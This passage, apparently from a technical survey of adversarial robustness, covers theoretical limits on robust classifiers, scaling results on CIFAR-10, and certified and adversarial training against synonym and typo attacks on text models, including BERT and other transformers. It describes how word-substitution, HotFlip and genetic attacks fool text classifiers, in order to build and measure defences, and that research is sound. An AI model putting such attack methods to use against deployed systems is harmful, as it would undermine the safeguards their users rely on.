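The bound is close to the best possible. A function with a smooth bump of the right height around each training input, and zero everywhere else, fits the data perfectly with a small Lipschitz constant and takes only $n(d+1)$ numbers to write down. It is useless as a classifier because it outputs zero for almost every new input. The law covers only how smoothly a model can fit its training data, not its robust accuracy on new data.

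Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the MNIST results, but call the comparison highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so $nd$ is about 47 million, far more parameters than the networks needed. They suggest replacing $d$ with an effective dimension, since digits fill only a small part of the space of possible images. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives about 1 to 10 million parameters, which overlaps the observed range.

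For ImageNet, they assume an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values, and estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion, so they raise the possibility that these networks were too small. The estimate depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. They also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 600 million parameters, a size researchers had already tried.

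The law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level, so stopping the training early avoids it. The strength of its bound also depends heavily on the isoperimetry assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and covers other measures of distance. But *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that for arbitrary bounded data, the known lower bound on $L$ is only of order $n^{1/d}$. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so the bound barely constrains $L$. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes other assumptions, for example by allowing models with several outputs, which most classifiers have.

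More and colleagues also tried to connect the law to performance on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke had left as an open problem. One of their steps shows that a smooth model that fits noise will look more robust in training than it is on new data. Suppose the noise level is 0.04, the training error is 0.01, and no permitted perturbation changes the output by more than 0.05. The worst-case training error is then at most $(\sqrt{0.01}+0.05)^2=0.0225$, but the error on new data is at least 0.04 even without an attacker.

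### Robustness on new inputs can take far more

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) compared the network size needed for robustness on training data with the size needed on new data. If two classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart and the perturbation limit is below $\epsilon/2$, a ReLU network with on the order of $nd$ parameters (ignoring logarithms) can correctly classify every allowed perturbation of $n$ training inputs, where $d$ is the input dimension. On new inputs, for some data, every network fails on a fixed share of perturbation sets unless its size grows exponentially with $d$, even when a flat boundary separates the classes.

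The construction uses a grid over all the coordinates except the last, with neighbouring points at least $2\epsilon$ apart. Each grid point gets a label by coin toss, and its last coordinate is set just above ½ if the label is positive and just below ½ if it is negative. A classifier that uses only the last coordinate is always right on unperturbed points, but a tiny perturbation can move that coordinate to exactly ½, where it no longer indicates the label. A robust classifier must therefore determine each label from the point's position in the grid, and since the labels have no pattern, the network must in effect store them. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image and $\epsilon=8/255$, the grid has about $10^{3600}$ points, and the lower bound on the number of parameters, ignoring constants, is more than $10^{600}$.

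As far as anyone knows, no photograph classifier faces a task like this. Ordinary learning is easy here only because one coordinate reveals the label by a tiny margin, and the rest of the input is arbitrary. Li and colleagues also studied data on a smooth surface with $k$ dimensions, where the required model size is exponential in $k$ instead of $d$. If $k$ were 30 for CIFAR-10 (an invented value), their lower bound would be about a thousand parameters, and any real network has many more.

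Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks have low robust accuracy because of limited expressive power rather than the training algorithms. They prove that this can happen, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does happen with photographs.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes one way robustness could use up capacity in trained networks. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. This works well if few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with one target feature, and the small contributions add up, much as they do in a linear classifier.

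Gorton and Lewis trained toy models to pass 100 features through 20 units. Adversarial training reduced the number of features that these models represented per unit. For ResNet18, a real image network, their evidence was only indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's internal activity into separate features, reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks' features overlapped less. If robust networks do have less of this overlap, called superposition, they need more units to represent the same number of features. This remains a hypothesis for ResNet18 because Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly there.

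### How far does scale go on CIFAR-10?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on size and data. They adversarially trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on between 5 and 100 million artificially generated CIFAR-10 images. To the results they fitted formulas such as

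$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. They let $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images.

The best earlier network was too large for the computation spent on it. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a network of 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%. The smaller network's higher accuracy is evidence that size is not the only bottleneck. When the images are good enough, network and dataset should grow at about the same rate.

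With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. Their model ranks first on the RobustBench leaderboard for changes of up to 8 levels, ahead of a model whose score fell from 75.28% to 73.10% under a further attack.

The formulas of Bartoldson and colleagues predict that further scaling will raise accuracy under attack slowly, and that it will level off near 90% even with perfect training images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that limit would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. Their best model took somewhat more than $10^{21}$. These are very long extrapolations from one family of networks and one training recipe, and Bartoldson and colleagues say that better algorithms and designs could reduce the computation needed.

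AutoAttack found perturbations that fooled the best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. To test whether people would do better, three members of the research team classified these perturbed images and got about 64% right on average. If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

This striking agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Three people from the same team are a small and unusual sample. The attack was designed to fool the network, not these people, so the result does not measure human accuracy under attack in the way that network accuracy is measured. The images were also hard, as the three people got more than one in ten wrong even without perturbations.

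### A robust classifier that training can't find

A task might have a small robust classifier that no practical algorithm can learn. Two groups of researchers have constructed tasks where this happens, although learning without the robustness requirement is easy.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) gave a classification task that a simple linear classifier can solve. A robust classifier also exists, and a learner with unlimited computing time could find it from relatively few examples. But no efficient learner can find it if it uses the data only through estimated averages. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended this result to all efficient learners, under a standard assumption from cryptography.

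*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) explains how the second construction works. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, say 100 bits, into a longer one, say 200 bits, that no fast program can tell apart from a truly random string.

1. Inputs in the first class consist of a 0 followed by an output of the generator. Inputs in the second class consist of a 1 followed by 200 random bits.
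2. The first bit gives the class, so ordinary learning is trivial.
3. An attacker who can change one bit sets the first bit to 0. The classifier must now tell the generator's outputs from random strings, which no fast program can do unaided.
4. The generator has a secret key that makes the distinction easy, so a fast robust classifier exists. The training examples don't reveal the key.

The classifier with the key can handle only a few changed bits, because it has to try every way of undoing them. There are about 1.3 million ways to undo three changes among 200 bits, but more than $10^{27}$ ways to undo 20. Degwekar and colleagues fixed this with error-correcting codes. In their version, the fast robust classifier tolerates changes to one eighth of the bits, and learning it is still infeasible. Their result assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert,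 exist. They also constructed tasks where robust classifiers exist but all of them are too slow to use.

Degwekar and colleagues proved a converse that makes it seem unlikely that classifying photographs is such a task. Any task that has a fast robust classifier which is infeasible to learn could be used to build a one-way function, and hence encryption. They would find it very surprising if telling cats from lorries could be used this way. Their optimistic interpretation is that an efficient learning method exists for natural tasks but nobody has found it yet. However, they count a classifier as infeasible to learn only if a single fast attack defeats every efficient learner, so a task could be hard in some weaker sense without yielding any cryptography.

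### When robustness has to cost accuracy

In some tasks, no classifier of any size can be both robust and as accurate as an ordinary one. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues published a simple example in 2019. Each input has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, both equally common, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature is equal to $y$ 95% of the time and to $-y$ otherwise.
- Each of 10,000 weak features is Gaussian, with mean $0.03y$ and variance 1.

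Each weak feature alone barely predicts the label, but the average of the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift all the weak features against the label. This moves the mean to $-0.03y$ and reduces the accuracy of the average to about 0.1%. The strong feature keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attacker.

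Could a cleverer classifier get 99% on unaltered inputs and 95% under attack? It could not. After the attack, the weak features of a positive input look exactly like those of an unaltered negative input. A positive input with a correct strong feature then can't be told apart from an unaltered negative input whose strong feature is wrong. Whenever the classifier answers "positive", it is right about the attacked input and wrong about the unaltered one. The attacked kind is 19 times as common (95% against 5%), and working through all the cases gives

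$$\text{accuracy under attack}\ \le\ 19\times\text{error on unaltered inputs}.$$

A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes the example with strong and weak features as a conflict for linear classifiers, but the argument works for every kind of classifier, so a larger model wouldn't help. The paper also mentions a problem by Preetum Nakkiran where the conflict does depend on using linear classifiers. Nakkiran concluded that lost accuracy can be a sign that the model is too simple, in which case a larger one might avoid the loss.

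Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that, for real images, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in the task. They found, as Li and colleagues report, that images of different classes are usually much further apart than the perturbation limit. If two classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart, a classifier that assigns every input to the nearer class is perfectly accurate, and no perturbation smaller than $\epsilon$ can fool it.

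The problem with this argument is that distances between images in a dataset provide little evidence about the classes those images come from. If we draw 50,000 inputs from the example with 10,000 weak features, any two of them will differ by several units in at least one feature, so the dataset will look extremely well separated for an attacker limited to 0.06. A classifier could be robust on all of these inputs, but no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new ones. Separation in a dataset rules out only the most obvious kind of conflict, where two known images with different labels share a perturbation.

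Morris and colleagues take a third approach and ask how far the best robust classifier is from the best ordinary one when the class of classifiers is unrestricted. For two classes with smoothly varying densities, they prove that within any bounded region the two decision boundaries are at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$ apart, or a constant times $\epsilon$ if the ordinary boundary is smooth enough. The accuracy lost to robustness therefore disappears as the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero.

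This bound applies to the distance between boundaries, but even a small shift can change the answer for many inputs if they lie close to the boundary. For smooth boundaries, the constant is typically proportional to the number of coordinates, so it may be very large for images. With a finite training set, the guarantee needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 8 levels, that is more than $10^{6900}$. The theorem is good evidence that robustness and accuracy are compatible in principle for small perturbations, but it gives no usable estimate for photographs.

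In practice, training for robustness has always reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the loss in 2017 was larger than it had to be. That year, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. The model of Bartoldson and colleagues reaches 93.68% and is much more robust than that network. Ordinary networks have also improved, to nearly 100%, so a gap of about six points remains.

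### Larger and combined perturbation sets

The example with strong and weak features also shows how the cost grows with the perturbation limit. For each limit, one can calculate the classifier with the highest possible accuracy under attack. It gives the weak features less and less influence as the attacker gets stronger:

| Attacker's limit per feature | Highest accuracy under attack | Same classifier, unaltered inputs |
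|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| 0.06 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

In this example, small perturbation limits barely reduce accuracy. Once the limit reaches 0.03, the attacker can cancel the weak features completely, so the best classifier ignores them. At a limit of 1, the attacker can also erase the strong feature, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

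An attacker may also be able to choose among several known sets, such as small changes to every pixel or large changes to a few. The perturbation set is then the union of these sets. Testing a model on each set separately isn't enough to determine its robustness to the union. A model that is robust on 70% of images for each of two sets may be robust to both on anywhere from 40% to 70% of images, depending on how much the failures overlap.

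Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh showed in 2019 that robustness to one set can rule out robustness to another. The same example shows this. Suppose one attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, and another can change any single feature by up to 2. Each is easy to resist on its own. A classifier that uses the strong feature is 95% accurate against the first attacker. The second attacker can flip the strong feature but hardly moves the average of 10,000 weak ones, so a classifier that uses that average stays about 99.9% accurate.

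No classifier can exceed 50% robust accuracy against an attacker who can choose either method. If a positive input has a correct strong feature, the attacker can shift its weak features so that they look negative. Flipping the strong feature of a negative input whose strong feature is correct produces the same kind of input, with a positive strong feature and negative-looking weak ones. Whichever label the classifier gives such inputs, it will be wrong about those that came from the other class. Inputs with a wrong strong feature pair up in the same way.

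This is a worst case, and real image features needn't conflict so completely. In 2020, Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed a method for training against a union of perturbation sets. At each step of the search for a perturbation, the method compares one candidate step per set and takes the one that raises the loss most. A better search like this helps find the worst perturbation in the union, but it can't remove a conflict between the sets.

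### Sets that change the right answer

All of this assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the perturbation set. The human comparison by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that this is not quite true even for CIFAR-10 at 8 levels. They counted a perturbed image as valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and GPT-4, a language model that can also classify images) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the 2,629 images no longer matched their labels.

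About 61% of the 727 images were ambiguous, with no clear object of any class. The other 39% were deceptive: most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One of these was a picture of a horse that no longer looked like a horse to the people who judged it.

If a perturbation makes a picture of a horse ambiguous, a model can still answer "horse" without being clearly wrong. But if the perturbed picture looks like a deer, the model must disagree with what people see to count as robust. About 280 of the 10,000 test images had such deceptive versions. A model that always agreed with people would fail on those, so its robust accuracy could be at most about 97%. The true limit may be lower, since the attack targeted one network and nobody looked for deceptive versions of the other 7,371 images.

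Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving the invalid images out of the benchmark. Their model's score then rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. So invalid images explain only a small part of the model's failures, and people still do much better on the remaining images. A fixed list of exclusions is imperfect, because an attack on another network may produce invalid versions of different images. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images, which would teach a network to give wrong answers.

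In 2020, Florian Tramèr and several co-workers deliberately looked for such changes. They altered images within the permitted limits until people assigned them to a different class, while robust models kept the original answer. For some of these models, a valid proof guaranteed that the answer would not change, and so guaranteed an error on the altered images.

For text, the problem starts with the lists of substitutes, because a word can be a good synonym in one sentence and a bad one in the next. Several substitutions that are each acceptable can also change the meaning when combined. For example, two replacements that a thesaurus would allow can turn "a funny, simple film" into "a strange, simplistic film", which changes praise into a complaint. In 2020, John Morris, Eli Lifland and colleagues asked people to judge texts produced by word-substitution attacks and found that the changes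 often failed to preserve the meaning. When a classifier changes its answer on such a text, an automatic test counts this as a failure, even though the new answer may be correct.

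## What happens when the perturbations are synonyms and typos?

Robust loss, attack accuracy and certified accuracy mean the same for text as for images, but the perturbation sets are structured differently. Each word in a text can be changed separately, so the number of variants multiplies with each added word. Jones and colleagues count 431,842,320 ways of putting at most one small typo into each word of "the movie was miserable". For sentences from film reviews, they report an average of $10^{97}$ variants.

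The small gradient steps that work on pixels also don't work on words. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers, but a step along that gradient almost never ends at the vector of a real word. HotFlip, a common attack, uses the gradient only to estimate how much each possible replacement would raise the loss, then makes the replacement with the highest estimate. The estimate treats the loss as linear between the two words' vectors, even though they can be far apart.

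### When the attacker can choose each word separately

A model that adds up one fixed score $v$ per word, plus a constant $b$, is still easy to attack. If $S_i$ is the list of words permitted at position $i$, the lowest total the attacker can reach is

$$\min_{z\in U(x)} s(z)=b+\sum_i\min_{w\in S_i}v(w).$$

With 100 words and nine choices for each, this takes 900 look-ups, although there are about $10^{95}$ variants.

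Two ReLUs are enough to spoil this. Suppose each word in a text counts as 0, but three of them have substitutes that count as 3, 5 and 9. The network adds up the counts to get $S$ and computes

$$\tfrac12-\mathrm{ReLU}(S-8)-\mathrm{ReLU}(8-S),$$

which is positive only if $S$ is exactly 8. An attacker who wants a positive score and always makes the best single replacement starts with the 9, which raises the score from −7.5 to −0.5. Any further change then lowers it, so the attacker never finds the solution, 3 and 5. With many words and large numbers, this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

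As with images, nothing suggests that trained classifiers contain puzzles this hard. But one word's influence on the classifier's answer does depend on the other words, so attacks on text usually rely on trial and error. The genetic attack in the experiments of Jia and colleagues keeps 60 altered versions of a text, and changes and recombines them for 40 rounds.

### Certified training on film reviews

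Jia and colleagues based their lists of substitutes on an earlier attack by Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues. The candidates for each word are up to eight of its nearest words in a set of word vectors that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. A language model, which estimates how probable a text is, then rules out candidates that fit badly with the six words on either side.

The earlier attack replaced words one at a time and recomputed the lists of allowed substitutes after every change. A word could drift far from the original, and it was hard to determine which texts the attacker could reach. Jia and colleagues compute every list from the original text and let each word change only once, so $U(x)$ contains exactly the combinations of entries from fixed lists. They apply the language-model filter only in testing, so they train the model on a larger set of perturbations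 than they test it on. The filter is imperfect, and one altered review has "some of the toughest writing" where the original had "worst".

Interval bound propagation requires a lower and an upper limit for every input number. For each word, Jia and colleagues take the vectors of its permitted substitutes and find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These limits define a box that also contains many points that don't correspond to any word. If two synonyms have the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box is the unit square, and the vector of an unrelated word may lie inside it. Rotating the vectors so that both synonyms lie on one axis would shrink the box to the line segment between them.

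The network can learn to do something like this because it passes standard word vectors through a trainable layer before drawing the boxes. Without that layer, or with boxes drawn before it, no convolutional network reached more than 52.2% certified accuracy, which is close to guessing. Robust training made the boxes narrower, relative to the spread of the vocabulary, for 78.2% of words with neighbours, compared with 54.5% for ordinary training.

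Text models also use operations that the image networks did not. Some multiply two uncertain numbers. The product's lower and upper limits are the smallest and largest of the four results from multiplying a limit of one number by a limit of the other. Attention, which lets a model weigh some words more heavily than others, uses a softmax to turn scores into shares that add up to 1. A word's share is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits.

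The training objective and its gradual schedule follow the image experiments of Gowal and colleagues:

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\kappa\,\bar L(\theta,x,y).$$

Over 20 to 50 passes through the data, the boxes grow from single points to full size, and $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 0.8 on the IMDB reviews or 0.5 on the other task. Growing the boxes slowly matters for text too. Starting with full-size boxes lowered certified accuracy on held-out reviews from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network, and from 68.8% to 46.6% for a model that averages the word vectors. Raising $\kappa$ gradually was unnecessary.

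The other task was SNLI, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The attacker may change only the second sentence. Data augmentation added four random variants of every training text. The table gives accuracy under the genetic attack, with certified accuracy in brackets. (An LSTM reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory.)

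| Task and model | Standard training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, average of word vectors | 9.6% (0.8%) | 34.6% (3.5%) | 70.5% (68.9%) |
| IMDB, convolutional network | 7.9% (0.1%) | 35.2% (0.3%) | 75.0% (74.2%) |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9% (0.0%) | 33.0% (0.0%) | 64.7% (63.0%) |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | 40.5% (2.3%) | 68.5% (7.7%) | 75.0% (72.7%) |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% (1.4%) | 70.8% (1.4%) | 73.7% (72.4%) |

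The two figures are within 2.5 points of each other for the certified models, so their robust accuracy is known quite precisely, but the robust accuracy of the augmented models could be anywhere between almost nothing and their accuracy under attack. Augmentation looks much better on SNLI, probably because the attacker can change only one short sentence. IMDB reviews can run to hundreds of words, and one has $10^{271}$ permitted versions. Training on as many as 64 random variants per review still didn't produce a highly robust model.

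Certified training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, the simpler model's accuracy fell from 83% to 79%. The certified network misclassifies about 19% of IMDB reviews without an attack, and the attack adds about 6 points, so most of the remaining errors don't depend on the attack. The network also classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, a lower accuracy than the ordinary network's on new reviews. Making it wider or deeper didn't help, which suggests that the cause isn't a lack of capacity. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might help.

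The number of words the attacker had to change also differed between the models. Replacing "found" with "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than" was enough to make the ordinary network misclassify a negative review as positive. Other reviews took many changes, in one case 15. Augmentation didn't prevent errors that took many changes, but certified training nearly eliminated them. The attack on the certified network either succeeded after a couple of changes or failed. This is plausible because the certified bound adds up the worst effect of every word, and training reduces the total.

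The certified network's failures were also mostly on reviews that it had classified with low confidence to begin with. It had given the right answer a probability above 70% in only 14% of them, compared with 92% for the ordinary network and 87% for the augmented one.

Certified training took two to four times as long as ordinary training. Afterwards, checking 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than 3 hours.

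### Trying every typo

The true robust accuracy of a text model is sometimes computable, if the attacker may change only a few symbols. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed up to three synonym replacements or three typos. For the typos, each character had one permitted replacement, a neighbouring key on the keyboard. A sentence with 205 replaceable characters then has

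$$1+205+\binom{205}{2}+\binom{205}{3}=1{,}436{,}026$$

variants, which was the largest number for any sentence in their film-review test set, SST. A small network can classify them all.

The experiments compared this exhaustive check with HotFlip, which was also used for adversarial training. On AG News, a collection of news stories, the attacker could make only two typos, because checking three would have taken too long.

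| Attacker and training | Unaltered | Under HotFlip | Every variant tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typos: standard | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| SST, typos: augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| SST, typos: adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, typos: certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, synonyms: adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, synonyms: certified | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
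| AG News, typos: adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| AG News, typos: certified | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

On SST, a network adversarially trained against typos still fails on three-quarters of sentences, although the training seems to protect it almost completely. HotFlip, which searches for harmful typos, missed them for 26% of sentences on the standard network and 49% on the adversarially trained one. As with single-step training on images, the network had learned to resist the search more than the typos themselves.

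The synonym results were much less dramatic. With up to three synonym substitutions, no SST sentence had more than 5,136 variants, and adversarial training did nearly as well as certified training.

Later work suggests that text can be searched more effectively than HotFlip searches it. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) tested networks with one convolutional layer against an attacker who may insert, delete or replace a single character. On all four datasets, accuracy under a newer attack, Charmer, was within 0.2 points of accuracy under exhaustive search. A single edit is an easier problem than three simultaneous typos, but the result shows that a good search can succeed even when the changes are discrete.

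Huang and colleagues needed a different shape from the box of Jia and colleagues for their bounds. A box that lets any one word change has to let them all change at once. They start instead from the sentences $p_1,\dots,p_M$ that differ from $x$ by a single replacement, move each one $\delta$ times as far from $x$, and take the smallest convex region that contains $x$ and all of these points. This region contains every sentence with $\delta$ replacements, since such a sentence is an average of $\delta$ of the corners:

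$$x+\sum_{k=1}^{\delta}(p_k-x)=\frac1\delta\sum_{k=1}^{\delta}\big(x+\delta(p_k-x)\big).$$

The extreme values of the first layer occur at the corners, so the method passes each corner through that layer and records the minimum and maximum for every unit. It uses ordinary intervals for the later layers. The bounds are loose when the corners are far apart, so the choice of word vectors matters. Switching to vectors that put synonyms close together let the method certify up to 33.2% more SST sentences, even after ordinary training.

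### Adversarial training between the words

Jia and colleagues point out that gradient-based adversarial training would become possible for text if a continuous region replaced the separate word vectors. Takeru Miyato and colleagues had already trained text classifiers on slightly shifted word vectors in 2016. They did this to improve ordinary accuracy, not as a defence, because no text produces the shifted vectors.

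A better match for word substitution is to blend the permitted words. At each position, the attacker picks a weighted average of their vectors,

$$\tilde v_i=\sum_{w\in S_i}\lambda_{i,w}\,v(w),\qquad \lambda_{i,w}\ge0,\quad \sum_{w\in S_i}\lambda_{i,w}=1,$$

and improves the weights $\lambda$ by following the gradient. Xinshuai Dong and colleagues trained text classifiers in this way in 2021. The set of blends contains every real substitution, and it fits inside the box that interval bounds use, so the network has less to guard against than in certified training.

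Searching over blends of word embeddings supplies the gradient that discrete substitutions lack, but as in any adversarial training, the search may miss the worst case. It may also settle on a blend that matches no real word, while the worst combination of real words is a different one. Anyone who trains this way still has to test with real substitutions.

Typos cause a further problem for BERT and similar models, which split text into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. "Miserable" may be one token, while "misreable" breaks into several. The two versions then have different numbers of vectors, so they can't be blended. Jones and colleagues say this is why PGD training could not be applied to BERT.

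### Why the bounds did not reach BERT

The networks certified so far have only a few layers. BERT's smaller version has twelve, each containing attention. Jones and colleagues list three obstacles to certified training on BERT: the varying number of tokens, bounds that loosen with depth, and an activation function that isn't monotonic, so its extremes over an interval may not be at the endpoints. The activation function is probably the least serious obstacle, because it has a single shallow dip at a known place.

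Attention makes interval bounds even looser. Suppose a model divides its attention between two words, and an attacker can push each word's score anywhere between −1 and 1. Interval bounds allow both words a share of up to 0.88 at once, even though the two shares must add up to 1. The model then multiplies these shares by other uncertain numbers and adds the results, and the next layer starts from the inflated intervals.

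*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification method for transformers, the family of attention-based networks that includes BERT. The method bounds each unit's value with linear functions of the altered word's vector instead of fixed numbers. When two units depend on the same word, the bounds preserve that relationship, so their errors can cancel.

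Products need special treatment. If $a$ lies between $l_a$ and $u_a$, and $c$ between $l_c$ and $u_c$, then $(a-l_a)(c-l_c)$ and $(a-l_a)(u_c-c)$ can't be negative. Multiplying out gives a flat lower and a flat upper limit:

$$l_c a+l_a c-l_a l_c\ \le\ ac\ \le\ u_c a+l_a c-l_a u_c.$$

The softmax is a chain of exponentials, a sum and a division, and the method bounds each step in turn.

Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one to three layers on Yelp reviews. They asked how far a single word's vector could move, in Euclidean distance, without changing the model's prediction. For comparison, they searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest real word that did change it. No valid certificate can extend beyond the distance to that word.

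| Layers | Nearest harmful word | Certified by intervals | Certified by linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.483 |
| 2 | 1.103 | $2.2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.149 |
| 3 | 1.090 | $7.1\times10^{-10}$ | 0.072 |

The distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changes with depth, which suggests that deeper networks are little more fragile, but the certified distance shrinks. Each extra layer divides the interval result by several hundred or more. The linear bounds are far better, but with two more layers they fall from about half of the distance to the nearest harmful word to 7% of it. On SST they certify more, 69% with one layer and 29% with three. These figures are averages over 10 sentences of at most 32 words, with only one word altered. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly.

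Gregory Bonaert and colleagues followed in 2021 with a method that writes each unit's value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns and uses the fact that attention shares add up to 1. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), which looks for the exact smallest harmful perturbation, identifies only these two earlier lines of work on verifying transformers.

Jia and colleagues trained their networks to have tight interval bounds, and the same approach might work for transformers. But BERT owes much of its accuracy to pretraining on a huge collection of text, which did not optimize for tight bounds. Retraining it until a dozen layers gave tight intervals would probably destroy much of what it had learned. The existing guarantees for BERT come from methods that avoid propagating bounds through it, such as voting over its predictions on randomly altered copies of a text.

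### Inserting and deleting characters

Real typos add and drop letters as well as replacing them. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters that turns one into the other. Interval bounds don't suit the set of texts within a given Levenshtein distance, because they need a fixed number of inputs, and deleting one letter shifts the position of every later one. Even without insertions and deletions, a box that allows any character to replace any other contains every text of the same length.

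Random deletion, as in *RS-Del* (2023), gives guarantees for this distance that hold with high probability. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found one that involves no chance and takes a single pass through the network. They limit how much one edit can change the difference between two class scores. For a network with one convolutional layer, the limit is

$$G=\|w_y-w_{\hat y}\|\cdot\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{q}\|K_j\|\Big)\cdot M.$$

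$M$ is the most that one edit can change the sequence of character vectors. For an insertion or deletion, this is the length of the longest vector, and for a replacement, it is the largest distance between two vectors. The convolution covers $q$ characters at a time, so an edited character affects up to $q$ outputs, each through one of the weight matrices $K_j$. The last layer compares the scores of classes $y$ and $\hat y$ using the weights $w_y$ and $w_{\hat y}$. If the correct class leads by 2.5 and one edit can reduce that lead by at most $G = 1$, two edits can't change the answer.

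$G$ is a Lipschitz constant and, as with images, it is far too large in ordinary networks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its own Lipschitz bound during training, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below. For each dataset, the table shows the version of their network with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. "Exact" means they tried every permitted text.

| Dataset | Unaltered | One edit, exact | One edit, intervals | One edit, new method | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, new method |
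|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

The interval method in this comparison has to run the first layer on every edited text, up to 85,686 for a single AG News story, so it takes about as long as running the whole network on each one. It also can't handle texts with two edits. The new method takes about a hundredth of a second, but outside Fake-News its guarantees are far weaker than the networks' actual robustness.

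Limiting $G$ also lowers accuracy a lot. On held-out SST-2 sentences, a network of this kind got 86% to 89% right after ordinary training and 63% to 67% with the limit. Always guessing the more common label would have scored about 56%. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because a single character matters less in them.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues name several obstacles to extending the method to transformers. A single typo can change how the tokenizer splits the text, and no one has established a limit on that effect. Transformers that read characters directly tend to classify poorly. The sensitivity of ordinary attention also has no finite limit.

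### Merging words that typos can confuse

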